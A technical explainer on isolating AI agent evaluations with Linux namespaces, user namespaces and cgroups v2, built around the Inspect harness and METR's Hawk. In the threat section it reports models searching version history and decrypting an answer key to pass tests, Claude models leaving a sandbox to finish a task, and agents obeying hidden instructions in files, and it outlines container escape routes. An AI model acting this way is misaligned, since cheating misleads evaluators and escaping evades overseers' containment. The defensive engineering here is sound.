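# Process-level isolation for AI evaluations with seccomp-bpf, cgroups v2, namespaces and gVisor

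## What an evaluation sandbox confines, and why the kernel matters

An AI agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can act on a computer as well as write text. Companies, governments and independent testers evaluate agents by giving them tasks, such as repairing a program or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server, and watching what they do. The agent's commands run on a real machine, and a sandbox is the confined environment that keeps them away from the rest of that machine. Some sandboxes are virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer with its own operating system. Process-level isolation instead confines individual running programs on a machine they share with others. On Linux it relies mainly on four mechanisms: namespaces, control groups (cgroups) version 2 and seccomp-bpf, which are part of Linux, and gVisor, which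 is a separate open-source program.

### The path of one tool call

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how the parts fit together. An evaluation in Inspect consists of samples, each one task for the model to attempt. Suppose a sample involves a file of notes, and the model tries to read it with the Python command `python3 -c "print(open('notes.txt').read())"`.

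The harness, the trusted program that runs the evaluation, sends the conversation so far to the model, which usually runs on a provider's remote servers. The model replies with text that names a tool, here the shell, and gives the command as its argument. The command does not run until the harness calls its own function for the shell tool, which passes the command to the sandbox through an interface called `sandbox().exec()`. If the evaluator has chosen Docker, a container program, the command starts as a new process in a container that Inspect created for this sample alone. Python prints the contents of the file, Inspect collects the output, and the harness adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit, and then Inspect removes the container.

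AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that an Inspect tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it sends through the `sandbox()` interface runs in the container. A custom tool that downloads a web page directly in Python therefore has the harness's network access, however restricted the container is. Inspect also has a `local` option, which offers the same interface without confinement. Commands then run in the same file system as the evaluation, and AISI's *Sandboxes* recommends the option only where the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

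AISI deliberately put the harness outside the sandbox. The main security argument in its August 2025 post, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, is that commands come from outside the sandbox, so Inspect initiates everything that happens inside. This slightly overstates Inspect's control, because one shell command can start any number of further programs without Inspect being notified of each one. The separation still matters because the agent's code can't directly control the program that records and scores its work. However, the harness has to read output that untrusted code produced, and AISI names attacks on Inspect's Python code from inside the sandbox as a risk it may face in future.

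METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, makes the same separation in Hawk, its platform for running Inspect evaluations at scale. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the runner, which calls the model, as trusted and the sandbox, which holds no key to the model's API, as untrusted. Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork, a desktop product, for reliability. The first version ran both the agent's control loop and the code inside a virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, moving only the loop out of the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, because the machine still limited which files and networks the code could reach.

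The sandbox confines whatever code the model causes to run, normally a shell, a Python interpreter or a compiler. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay outside the sandbox on the provider's servers, and the sandbox does not limit what text the model can generate.

If an evaluator hosts the model on the same machine that runs untrusted code, the sandbox also has to protect the weight files and the software that serves the model, since code that escapes could copy or alter the model under test. AISI hosts large open-weight models itself, and its AISI Engineering Playbook treats this as a separate layer of infrastructure from the one that isolates untrusted code. Isolation is also harder when the agent's own code needs a graphics processor (GPU). Hawk can put a stronger boundary than an ordinary container around most sandboxes, but METR's *Isolation Levels* notes that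 none of its hardened options passes a GPU through. When an evaluation asks for one of those options, Hawk therefore rejects any container that requests a GPU. The evaluator can usually override this with an explicit setting, and the container then runs as an ordinary one. For GPU tasks that also run untrusted code, METR advises compensating by cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely, having people approve actions or using dedicated machines.

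### What happens when Python opens a file

The same one-line command shows most of the operating-system concepts that the four mechanisms depend on.

Running the Python interpreter, which is a file on disk, creates a process. A process is a running program with its own memory, an identifying number and a user on whose behalf it runs. The processor runs ordinary processes in a restricted mode, in which they can compute but cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another process's memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in a privileged mode and controls memory, files, devices and processes.

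To open `notes.txt`, Python therefore has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes system calls as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel, and says that programs generally make them through wrapper functions in a library rather than directly. On a current Linux system, Python's `open()` leads to a library function of the same name, which makes a system call named `openat`. The processor then switches into privileged mode and runs kernel code, which follows the path to the file, compares the file's permissions with the identity of the process, and either refuses the request or returns a small whole number.

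That number is a file descriptor, the process's handle on the open file. It is often 3, because 0, 1 and 2 are already used for standard input, standard output and standard error. Python then calls `read` on descriptor 3 to get the text and `write` on descriptor 1 to print it. The kernel checks the file's permissions when it opens the file, but not again at each read. A process that inherits an open descriptor can therefore use a file it could not have opened itself, so whoever builds a sandbox has to check which descriptors are passed into it as well as which paths it contains.

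Now suppose that the file's permissions allow nobody to read it. Python run by an ordinary user gets an error, but Python run by root prints the text. Root is the user whose effective ID is 0, and on traditional Unix systems its processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided this power into separate units called capabilities, according to the Linux man page *capabilities(7)*. Different capabilities cover overriding file permissions, changing the network configuration and loading code into the kernel. A process can run as root without most of them, and if it lacks those that override file permissions, it can't read the file. At Hawk's "strict" level, METR lets an agent run as root in its container with only a few of root's usual powers.

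A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel restricts. The host is the machine, physical or virtual, whose Linux kernel runs the sandbox. The processes usually get their own file tree, unpacked from a prepared image, so `notes.txt` refers to the container's copy, and they can't see a file of the same name elsewhere on the host. A program called the container runtime reads a configuration, requests the restrictions from the kernel and starts the container's first process. Docker usually uses runc as its runtime, and gVisor provides a replacement called runsc. With runc, Python's `openat` call goes to the host's kernel, as it would without a container.

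### One kernel under every container

A flaw in the Python interpreter may let an attacker do anything that the Python process could do. A flaw in the kernel is worse, because the kernel enforces the limits on that process and every other one. According to METR's definition of "kernel", code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* contrasts them with the company's newer sandboxes for coding agents, each of which runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Sharing a kernel matters more for evaluations than for a single server because evaluators run many samples at once. By default, Inspect's Docker option allows two sandboxes per processor, so a machine with 32 processors may have 64 containers calling one kernel. Code that exploits a kernel flaw from one container could reach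 the other 63, as well as the harness and its logs and credentials if the harness runs on the same machine.

The developers of gVisor argue that a program confined only by the kernel's own features is "only one system call away from host compromise". Their reasoning is sound, although the call has to reach a flaw in code that the restrictions still expose. The attack surface of a component is all the code in it that an untrusted program can cause to run, and for the Linux kernel this includes file systems, networking, memory management and much else. Restrictions reduce that surface, but the code still exposed and the code that enforces the restrictions are both part of the kernel that everyone on the machine depends on.

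AISI tells evaluators not to rely on a non-root user to contain an adversarial model, since a capable one may get root in its container. Containment then depends on which capabilities that root user has and which kernel handles its system calls. In METR's Hawk, an ordinary container's system calls go to the shared host's kernel. Under gVisor they go to a second kernel that runs as a normal program on the host, and in a microVM they go to the microVM's own kernel. Many evaluators also rent hosts that are themselves virtual machines. Taking over such a host's kernel still exposes every container on it, but the attacker must also escape the virtual machine to reach the hardware or other customers.

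### What the sandbox has to withstand

Having a person approve every command does not remove the need for a sandbox. When Anthropic tried approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent, it found that users accepted about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. Approvals would be unlikely to work better in an evaluation with thousands of samples, which is why there is interest in limits that hold whatever the agent tries.

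The most common problem is accidental damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong directory or changing a setting that something else relies on. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary current concern. A disposable container confines most of this damage, as long as the agent can't write to anything outside it. Inspect therefore blocks Docker configurations that give a sandbox write access to the host's directories. Even one such directory could let an agent change the settings under which later samples run.

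Programs can also exhaust a machine's resources, even by accident, through an endless loop or a script that keeps claiming memory. On a shared host, this harms other programs first. The effect can be hard to see in the results because code benchmarks often count a timeout as a wrong answer, so a shortage of resources can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the model. Inspect lets a sandbox report whether the command exceeded its deadline or the sandbox failed to respond, and AISI shows how a scorer can use this to keep sandbox failures out of the scores. Inspect also limits the data returned to the harness, by default to 10 megabytes for each output stream and 100 megabytes for a file. The example configurations in AISI's documentation limit a container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory.

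Models may also cheat on evaluations. Anthropic has seen its own models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark during the run and decrypt its answer key. Inspect provides a separate sandbox for each sample, which keeps one attempt's files away from another. METR suggests keeping reference solutions and hidden tests in a separate container with no network access, which the harness can still reach by another route. Neither measure helps if the answers are inside the agent's own container, as they may be if it holds a version history. Kernel features can't fix this, because the fault is in the task.

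Deliberate attacks are the hardest case, and evaluators sometimes ask for them. AISI tests whether agents can escape, and in March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for measuring that ability safely. The 2025 toolkit post treated models that attack their sandboxes for their own purposes as a subject for research on future defences. Accidents and attacks have since become harder to tell apart. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" left a sandbox to complete a task, which is neither an accident nor sabotage. An agent may also be following instructions hidden in a file it read. The kernel receives the same system calls in all these cases, so the boundary has to hold regardless of motive.

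### Tooling, host and network

AISI's sandboxing protocol, which accompanies the toolkit, describes isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation controls which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's interaction with outside systems, including the internet.

An evaluation can be strong on one axis and weak on another. A model that can only answer questions and call a calculator needs little host isolation, because it has no way to run its own code. A container that nobody could break out of can still send data to any address if its network is open. A web search tool that runs in the harness keeps working after the evaluator cuts the container off from every network, because the search doesn't pass through the container.

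The four mechanisms belong mainly to the host axis, though a namespace can also leave a process without a network connection. Namespaces control what a process can see, cgroups v2 limits how much memory, processor time and other resources it can use, seccomp-bpf restricts which system calls it can make, and gVisor determines which kernel answers those calls.

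## Namespaces and what a process can see

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource, such as the list of running processes or the tree of files. When a process changes the resource, only members of its namespace see the change. Linux has eight types of namespace, according to the *namespaces(7)* man page. Every process belongs to one of each type that its kernel supports, whether or not it runs in a container (*Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers*, 2021). An ordinary program shares the namespaces that the kernel created at boot, while a program in a container has some of its own. The container runtime determines which ones, so two containers on the same host may differ in what they can see.

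| Type | What becomes private | What an evaluation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The list of mounts, and so the file tree | A sample sees the files of its own image instead of the host's |
| PID | Process numbers | A sample can't list or signal the processes of another sample |
| Network | Network devices, addresses, routes and ports | A sample can run with no connection, and many samples can each use port 8080 |
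| User | User and group numbers, and capabilities | Root in a sample can be an ordinary user on the host |
| IPC | Some channels between processes, namely System V objects such as shared memory, and POSIX message queues | Programs in different samples can't exchange data through these channels |
| UTS | The hostname and the NIS domain name | A task can set the hostname it needs without renaming the host |
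| Cgroup | The apparent top of the cgroup tree | A sample can't see where its own cgroup sits among the host's |
| Time | The clocks that count from startup | A sample can have its own uptime, but not its own date |

In an example session in the Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)*, a shell inside a PID namespace has process number 1, and `ps` lists only the shell and itself. The session mounts a new `/proc` before running `ps`, because `ps` reads process information from that directory and the host's copy would still list the host's processes. A process inside the namespace also can't use a process number to send a host process a signal, such as the order to terminate, because the kernel looks up the number in the sender's own PID namespace.

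Running `ps` on the host still lists the sandbox's processes, under different process IDs, so an evaluator can watch and stop them. If process 1 of the namespace exits, the kernel kills every other process in it, which prevents an agent from leaving a program running after its sample ends.

A new network namespace has only a loopback device, which the programs inside can use to reach each other. A sample therefore starts offline and can't reach services that listen on the host's loopback address. If the task needs a connection, the runtime has to add one.

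### Creating and joining namespaces

Linux has three main system calls for putting processes in namespaces. `clone` creates a process and puts it in a new namespace of each type the caller requests with a flag. `unshare` moves the calling process into new namespaces, and `setns` moves it into existing ones. When a harness runs a second command in a Docker container, the runtime uses `setns` to put the new process in the first command's namespaces. A process can't change its own PID namespace, so for that type `unshare` and `setns` affect only the children it creates afterwards.

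To use `setns`, a process needs a file descriptor for the namespace, which it can get from the directory `/proc/<pid>/ns`. The directory has an entry for each namespace type, such as `uts:[4026531838]`, and two processes share a namespace if their entries for that type match. An evaluator can compare the entries of a sandboxed process with those of a host process to see which namespaces they still share.

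### Replacing the file tree

A new mount namespace hides nothing at first, because it starts with a copy of its creator's mounts. A mount attaches a file system, or a directory from one, at some point in the file tree. To hide the host's files, the runtime has to put a different directory at the top of the tree and then detach the old tree. The system call that makes the swap is `pivot_root`, and the Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)* includes a short program that uses it to confine a process to a directory such as `/tmp/rootfs`:

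1. Create a process in a new mount namespace with `clone`.
2. Mark all its mounts as private, so that later changes don't spread to the host's mount namespace.
3. Mount `/tmp/rootfs` onto itself, because `pivot_root` accepts only a mount point as the new root.
4. Create a directory inside it, `oldrootfs`, to hold the old tree.
5. Call `pivot_root`. The directory `/tmp/rootfs` becomes `/`, and the host's tree moves to `/oldrootfs`.
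6. Change the working directory to the new `/`.
7. Unmount `/oldrootfs` and delete the empty directory.
8. Start the program that is to run in the sandbox.

Between steps 5 and 7, the process can still reach the host's files under `/oldrootfs`. After step 7, no path leads to them. The swap doesn't move anything on disk. In the example, the directory that becomes `/` has the identifying number 319459 both before and after. An older call, `chroot`, also changes where a process's paths begin, but it leaves the host's mounts in the namespace, so a privileged process that escapes can reach more of the host's files.

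### Root inside, user 100000 outside

If a container has no user namespace of its own, its root user is also root to the host's kernel. An attacker who breaks out of it is then root on the host, as Kubernetes (2026) warned when it announced its own support for user namespaces. A user namespace prevents this by giving each user inside a different number outside. The runtime writes the translation to a file called `uid_map`, for example:

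`0 100000 65536`

The first number is where the range starts inside the sandbox, the second is where it starts on the host, and the third is its length. Each user's number on the host is their number inside plus 100,000, so root, user 0, is user 100000 on the host, and the last user, 65535, is 165535. A second sandbox could have the map `0 165536 65536`, which starts at the next free number, so the two would share no host users. A similar file, `gid_map`, translates groups. The kernel accepts only one write to each file, so code inside the sandbox can't extend its range later.

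The kernel compares host numbers when it checks permissions. If a file that only the host's user 1000 may read becomes visible in the first sandbox by mistake, an agent running there as user 1000 can't read it, because the kernel treats the agent as user 101000. Becoming root inside the sandbox doesn't help. Root may hold the capability that overrides file permissions, but the kernel applies it only to files whose owner and group both have numbers in the map. This file's owner has none, so the capability doesn't apply, and the sandbox shows the file as belonging to user 65534, a number Linux uses for owners it can't translate. The agent can still read any exposed file that everyone on the host may read.

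The first process in a new user namespace has every capability there and none in the namespace it came from. What those capabilities allow depends on which other namespaces the user namespace owns. Each namespace of another type belongs to the user namespace its creator was in when creating it. If root inside the sandbox tries to change the hostname, the kernel checks for the required capability in the user namespace that owns the sandbox's UTS namespace.

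Root inside the sandbox can change the sandbox's hostname, configure its network devices and mount `/proc` or a temporary in-memory file system if its user namespace owns the relevant namespaces and the runtime has left it the necessary capabilities. It can usually also install packages. It cannot set the system clock, load kernel modules, create devices or mount a file system from a disk, because these require privilege in the initial user namespace, which exists from boot.

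If the agent escapes through a flaw in the runtime, it runs on the host as user 100000, which has no special privileges and owns only the sandbox's files. The user ID mapping doesn't help if the agent takes over the kernel.

### What crosses the boundary

Several resources, including the date, have no namespace. A process with the privilege to change the date changes it for every sample on the host. The kernel publishes information and accepts settings through two directories, `/proc` and `/sys`, and parts of these also describe the whole machine. A program that reads `/proc/meminfo` in a container normally finds the host's total memory, and may then try to use more than its sandbox allows. Writing to some files under `/proc/sys` changes settings for the whole host, so runtimes hide parts of both directories and make other parts read-only.

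A container can access a mounted directory because someone chose to share it. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024) concludes that a container's isolation depends on its mounts as much as on its namespaces, and that a badly chosen mount can expose sensitive data or even the host's controls. Open file descriptors can also give a container access by accident. In January 2024, a flaw in runc left one open when a container started, which gave the container access to the host's files. The mount namespace was intact, as shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) notes, but it determines only which paths a process can look up. In 2025, three more runc flaws let containers write to protected paths on the host.

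A malicious container can also attack the host through trusted host tools that handle the container's files. According to *Bulkhead* (2026), the host and its containers share one file-system layer in the kernel, and that layer can't distinguish a container's files from the host's when a host process opens them. The tool has to make that check itself, and if the check is wrong, the container can make it act on the host's files. This matters to evaluators because harnesses regularly copy files in and out of sandboxes.

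Namespaces also leave the kernel's code callable, so a process that can't see the host's network devices still uses the host kernel's networking code. The shayon.dev essay therefore calls namespaces "visibility walls, not security boundaries". This goes a little too far, because a process can't open a file it has no way to name, and a user namespace takes away real privilege. But the evidence supports the essay on kernel attacks. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes an analysis that found capabilities, seccomp and access-control modules more effective at preventing privilege escalation than namespaces and cgroups.

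Containers can learn about each other through the kernel's file cache. Containers from the same image normally share its read-only files, and the kernel keeps one cached copy of the parts used recently. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes earlier work in which two containers could use the state of this cache to communicate secretly, and one could infer some of what another was doing. This is a minor risk for most evaluations, but it matters if the result depends on samples being unable to coordinate. A second kernel doesn't remove all such sharing, because gVisor and Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, still rely on the host's kernel for various resources (*Locked In, Leaked Out*, 2025).

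### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Creating any type of namespace except a user namespace requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a capability that covers many administrative operations. Since version 3.8, Linux itself has let any process create a user namespace, and the capabilities the process gains inside it are enough to create the other seven types. An ordinary user can therefore build a sandbox without root privileges. Web browsers do this to confine the pages they display, and some container runtimes do it so that no part of them has to run as root.

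The objection to user namespaces is that they let ordinary users call kernel code that Linux once reserved for administrators. Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, explains that this would be a problem even if the user namespace code had no bugs, because a user could exploit a bug in any of the newly reachable code. A non-root agent in a container could do the same unless something stops it from creating namespaces.

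Two recent flaws fit this argument. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71066* (January 2026) described a memory-safety flaw in the kernel's network code that attackers could trigger only if they could create new user and network namespaces. In February 2026, kernel developers fixed another flaw, this one in the packet-filtering code. The Hacker News reported that ordinary accounts could reach it through user namespaces and that Ubuntu rated its severity 7.8 out of 10.

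It's harder to say how much of the overall risk comes from this route. Loutfi cites a Google report as saying that 44% of the exploits Google saw needed unprivileged user namespaces, but the linked post doesn't give that number. Google (2023) does report that 60% of the past year's submissions to its reward programme for kernel exploits used io_uring, a newer kernel interface for reading and writing data. Even if the 44% is right, more than half of the exploits would have worked without user namespaces. People who submit exploits for money also choose the easiest route, so some who relied on user namespaces would have found another way if these had been unavailable.

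Google's later rules suggest that exploits are harder without unprivileged user namespaces. When the programme's main target ran Linux 6.1, Google paid a base reward of $21,337 and added $20,000 if the exploit worked without them.

The opposing evidence comes mostly from containers. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* mentions several high or critical severity vulnerabilities that attackers could not exploit when user namespaces were active. Kubernetes (2025) published demonstrations for two of them, including the runc flaw of January 2024. These are useful tests of the mapping, but the project chose the cases and doesn't count the flaws the mapping fails to stop.

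I think the two sides are partly describing different things. The container evidence is about a runtime that puts root in a user namespace, while the exploit evidence is about an untrusted program that creates a user namespace for itself. An evaluator can often allow the first and block the second, because a runtime with root privileges can set up the user namespace and then use a seccomp filter to refuse the agent's requests for more namespaces.

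Linux distributions differ in how they restrict unprivileged user namespaces. Ubuntu, Debian and others carry a patch that lets an administrator turn them off for the whole machine, but Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes this as an emergency measure, because it breaks desktop environments, container runtimes and other software. Since 23.10, Ubuntu has offered a more selective restriction through AppArmor, a security module that limits each program according to a profile. Programs that need user namespaces get a profile that allows them. On Ubuntu 24.04, a program without a profile gets a default one that denies it capabilities inside the namespace, according to a message by Georgia Garcia quoted in *Linux: Disabling network namespaces* (Johansen, 2024).

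In 2025 the security company Qualys reported three ways around the restriction. Ubuntu replied that these weren't vulnerabilities, since an attacker who used them gained only what most distributions allow by default. Exceptions are hard to avoid because some permitted programs can run any other program. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* records that Ubuntu's developers initially planned no profile for bubblewrap, a small sandboxing tool, for this reason. An evaluator who starts sandboxes as an ordinary user on Ubuntu may therefore have to add a profile before the sandboxes work. Ubuntu itself switched the restriction off in the live image of version 25.10 in September 2025, after Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* reported that several desktop components were failing.

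### User namespaces in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system that runs containers, grouped into pods, across many machines. It added experimental support for user namespaces in version 1.25, and the feature became stable in version 1.36, in April 2026. The feature is available by default, but a pod uses it only if its configuration contains `hostUsers: false`. Without that line, the root user in the pod is also the root user on the host.

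When user namespaces are enabled for a pod, Kubernetes gives it a range of 65,536 user IDs that no other pod on the machine shares. The ranges start above 65,535 to avoid the IDs that the host's own users normally have. At the default limit of 110 pods per machine, the ranges take up 7,208,960 IDs.

File ownership was a major obstacle in developing user namespace support for Kubernetes. If root in a pod is user 100000 on the host, it can't write to a volume whose files belong to user 0. Kubernetes at first had to change the owner of every file in the volume, which made pods with large volumes slow to start. It now uses ID-mapped mounts, a kernel feature that translates file owners when the pod accesses the files, without changing the owners stored on disk.

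In practice, running a Kubernetes pod with a user namespace requires Linux 6.3 or later. Machines that use containerd to manage containers need version 2.0 or later, and those that use runc need version 1.2 or later. Ubuntu 26.04 exceeds all three minimums. A pod with a user namespace can't mount NFS network storage, use a raw disk or share the host's PID or IPC namespace. It normally can't share the host's network namespace either, although Kubernetes 1.36 added an experimental option for this, according to *User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36*.

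Kubernetes also presents user namespaces as a way to give a pod more privilege safely. With `hostUsers: false`, an evaluator can grant `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, which a task might need to set up a firewall, and the agent can then configure only the pod's own network. But the capability also lets the agent call more of the host kernel's network code, including the kind of packet-filtering code that needed fixing in February 2026. So although a user namespace makes root in a container less of a concern, it doesn't justify granting capabilities that the task doesn't need.

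## Control groups version 2 and what a process can use up

Namespaces hide samples from each other, but the samples still share the host's memory, processors and disks. Linux divides these among control groups (cgroups), each a group of processes with its own limits. Cgroups have two versions, and current Linux distributions use version 2 by default.

### One tree of groups

The kernel presents cgroups as directories, normally under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Creating a directory creates a cgroup, and writing a process ID to the `cgroup.procs` file in that directory moves the process into the cgroup. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup, so any process an agent's commands launch stays in the cgroup the container runtime chose for the sample. An evaluation host might have one cgroup called `harness` and another called `samples`, with `sample-1`, `sample-2` and so on inside `samples`.

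A controller is the part of the kernel that manages one resource, such as memory, along this tree. Controllers are off by default. To limit the memory of individual samples, the runtime writes `+memory` to the file `cgroup.subtree_control` at the top of the tree, and then to the file of the same name in `samples`. Files such as `memory.max` then appear in `sample-1` and `sample-2`. The runtime must work from the top down because a cgroup can distribute a resource only if its parent has distributed that resource to it. A limit on `samples` applies to all the samples together, and no setting further down can override it.

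Version 1 allowed any number of separate trees, each with its own controllers, so a process could belong to one group for memory and an unrelated one for processor time. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the newer version, explains that this flexibility had little practical use and made it hard for controllers to cooperate. Disk writes need that cooperation because the kernel normally holds written data in memory and copies it to the disk later. In version 2 the memory and disk controllers share a tree, so the kernel can charge the later copying to the sample that wrote the data. Version 2 also added a memory limit that slows processes down, whereas version 1's firm limit could only kill them.

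### What the kernel does at each limit

The runtime usually writes the following files from the container's configuration.

| File | Example | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | `3G` | Above this amount, slows the processes and tries to reclaim memory, but doesn't kill anything |
| `memory.max` | `4G` | Kills a process in the cgroup if it can't keep memory use within this amount |
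| `memory.oom.group` | `1` | Kills the whole cgroup together when memory runs out |
| `cpu.weight` | `100` | Sets the cgroup's share of processor time when others also want it |
| `cpu.max` | `200000 100000` | Pauses the processes once they have used their time for the current period |
| `pids.max` | `512` | Refuses to create another process, while existing ones continue |
| `io.max` | `8:16 rbps=2097152 wiops=120` | Delays disk reads above 2 MiB per second and writes above 120 operations per second on device 8:16 |
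| `cpuset.cpus` | `0-3` | Runs the processes only on the listed processors |

When a cgroup reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to free some memory, for example by discarding cached copies of files. If that fails, it starts the out-of-memory (OOM) killer, which normally kills one process and can leave the rest of the sample running without it. If the kernel kills a database server but not the tests that use it, the tests may fail in a way that looks like a bug in the agent's code. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the failure obvious, but it usually stops the whole container, so the agent loses the chance to see the error and try a method that needs less memory.

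Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main way to control memory, assuming that another program watches the cgroup and either gives it more memory or terminates its processes. Without such a program, a sample can run very slowly until its deadline, when the harness records a timeout. Version 2 limits swap, the disk space that the kernel uses as overflow for memory, through a separate file, `memory.swap.max`. A sample with a `memory.max` of 4 GiB can therefore hold more than 4 GiB of data if the host has swap, though it will run much more slowly.

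A harness can read `memory.events` to see how often the cgroup went over `memory.high` and how many of its processes the OOM killer ended. The file `memory.peak` gives the highest memory use so far.

The `pids.max` limit mainly defends against fork bombs, programs that endlessly start copies of themselves and can use up the machine's process IDs before they use much memory. The kernel also counts threads towards this limit, so a build tool with many threads can reach a limit that seemed high enough.

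### Eight threads with the time of two processors

The two numbers in `cpu.max` are the maximum processor time a cgroup can use in each period and the length of that period, both in microseconds. The setting `200000 100000` allows 200 ms of processor time every 100 ms, the equivalent of two processors running continuously.

Suppose a program in the sample runs eight busy threads on eight free processors. After 25 ms, the threads have used a total of 200 ms of processor time. The kernel then pauses all eight for the remaining 75 ms of the period, and the same thing happens in the next period.

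Over a full second the program gets two processors' worth of time, as intended. But a web server that receives a request just after its allowance runs out can't answer for 75 ms, so a test with a 50 ms deadline would fail. This can easily happen because many programs start one thread per processor they detect, and `cpu.max` doesn't change how many they detect. The file `cpu.stat` records how often the kernel paused the cgroup and for how long.

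With `cpuset.cpus` set to `0-1`, the eight threads would instead take turns on two processors, without the long shared pauses. Many programs would also detect only two processors and start fewer threads. Other samples can still use those processors unless the evaluator also sets up an exclusive partition.

`cpu.weight` matters only when cgroups compete for processor time. If two busy samples have weights of 100 and 300, they get a quarter and three quarters of the time. If the second sample goes idle, the first can use all of it. This wastes no capacity, but it makes a sample's speed depend on its neighbours, which is a problem when tasks have deadlines. A high weight is more useful for the harness, which has to stay responsive while the samples are busy.

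### Twenty samples on a 64 GiB machine

`memory.max` limits how much memory a cgroup can use but doesn't reserve any. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 samples on a machine with 64 GiB of memory and limits each to 4 GiB. The kernel accepts these limits even though they add up to 80 GiB. If every sample uses 3.5 GiB, none has reached its limit, but together they need 70 GiB. The machine runs out of memory, and the kernel may kill a process in any sample, or the harness.

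Running only 15 samples would lower the total of the caps to 60 GiB and leave 4 GiB for everything else. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep all 20 and set `memory.max` to 56 GiB on the parent cgroup, `samples`. The kernel can still kill a sample when memory runs short, but the samples can no longer take the memory the harness needs. The evaluator can also set `memory.min` on the harness's cgroup, which prevents the kernel from reclaiming the harness's memory below that amount.

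Reserving the full cap for every sample is safe but wastes memory. For *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code without resource limits on 111 software-engineering tasks with one model and on 33 of the same tasks with another, measuring memory once a second. The agent program used about 185 MB. Nearly all the variation came from the commands it ran, especially test suites, and peak memory per task ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB. In the most extreme case, a single task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4 to 1. Bursts generally lasted only a second or two.

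A cap near the average would therefore kill many useful commands, while reserving the peak would leave most of the memory idle most of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often ran the same tests three or more times in a row, and that up to 502 MB could remain in use afterwards, so a limit that is adequate for the first attempt may be too low for a later one.

The proposed system gives each command its own cgroup inside the sample's cgroup, and slows or freezes commands when memory runs short instead of killing them. A preliminary test replayed three recorded memory traces at once, which together needed about 1,233 MB when only 1,100 MB was available. The kernel killed one of the three processes without the system, but all three finished with it. The prototype needs kernel changes that were still under review in early 2026. A harness can already give each command its own cgroup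 to record how much memory it uses.

### Halting or ending a whole sample

Writing `1` to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups below it. The kernel also kills processes that start during the operation, so this is more reliable than working through a list of processes, which may miss new ones. The harness can then check the `populated` entry in `cgroup.events`, which changes to 0 when no live process remains.

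Writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze` stops the processes but keeps them in memory, and writing `0` lets them continue. An evaluator could freeze a sample to inspect suspicious behaviour, or to relieve an overloaded machine without losing the agent's work. Freezing may take a moment, so the harness should wait until `cgroup.events` shows `frozen 1`. Clocks keep running during the freeze, and a remote server may close its connection. The kernel records the total time a cgroup has spent frozen, which a harness can subtract from the task's elapsed time.

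Pressure readings can reveal a shortage before anything fails. The files `memory.pressure`, `cpu.pressure` and `io.pressure` show how much time processes have lost waiting for each resource. For example, `some avg10=20.00` in `memory.pressure` means that at least one process was waiting for memory during 20% of the last ten seconds. Memory pressure is a better sign of a shortage than the amount of memory in use, because a healthy program may fill all available memory with cached files that the kernel can discard.

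Zheng and colleagues argue that pressure readings come too late for agents because a monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to react. This seems too pessimistic for bursts that last a second or more. At the fastest growth they measured, 3 GB per second, a sample's memory use would rise by 150 MB in 50 ms, so a monitor would be too late only if the sample was already close to its limit. Pressure readings are in any case useful for detecting when a host is running too many samples, and an evaluator can save them to identify runs that may need repeating.

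### What these limits leave open

Cgroups control how much of the machine's resources a process uses. They don't restrict what it does, except that a small program attached to the cgroup can allow or refuse access to device files, such as those for disks and GPUs. A process limited to 1% of a processor can still read an exposed password or exploit a kernel flaw, though more slowly.

Disk capacity needs a separate limit. `io.max` restricts the rate of reading and writing, but a sample that writes 10 MB per second can still produce 288 GB in eight hours. Evaluators can prevent this with a file-system quota or by giving each sample a disk volume of fixed size. Files in a temporary in-memory file system count towards the sample's memory instead, and they continue to count until something deletes them, even if the program that wrote them has exited.

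The kernel's accounting is also imperfect, and Heo describes its memory tracking as "not completely water-tight". If two samples use the same cached file, the kernel normally charges the memory to whichever sample loaded it first. The same task may therefore use slightly more of its allowance in one run than in another. The kernel can charge delayed disk writes to the right sample only on certain file systems, including ext4, btrfs and xfs. On others, it charges them to the root control group, where no sample's limit applies.

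Samples still share hardware that cgroups don't divide, such as the processor's caches and the connection between processor and memory. Version 2 has no controller for network bandwidth either. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several tasks on one machine slowed each other's downloads, which left each agent less time before its deadline.

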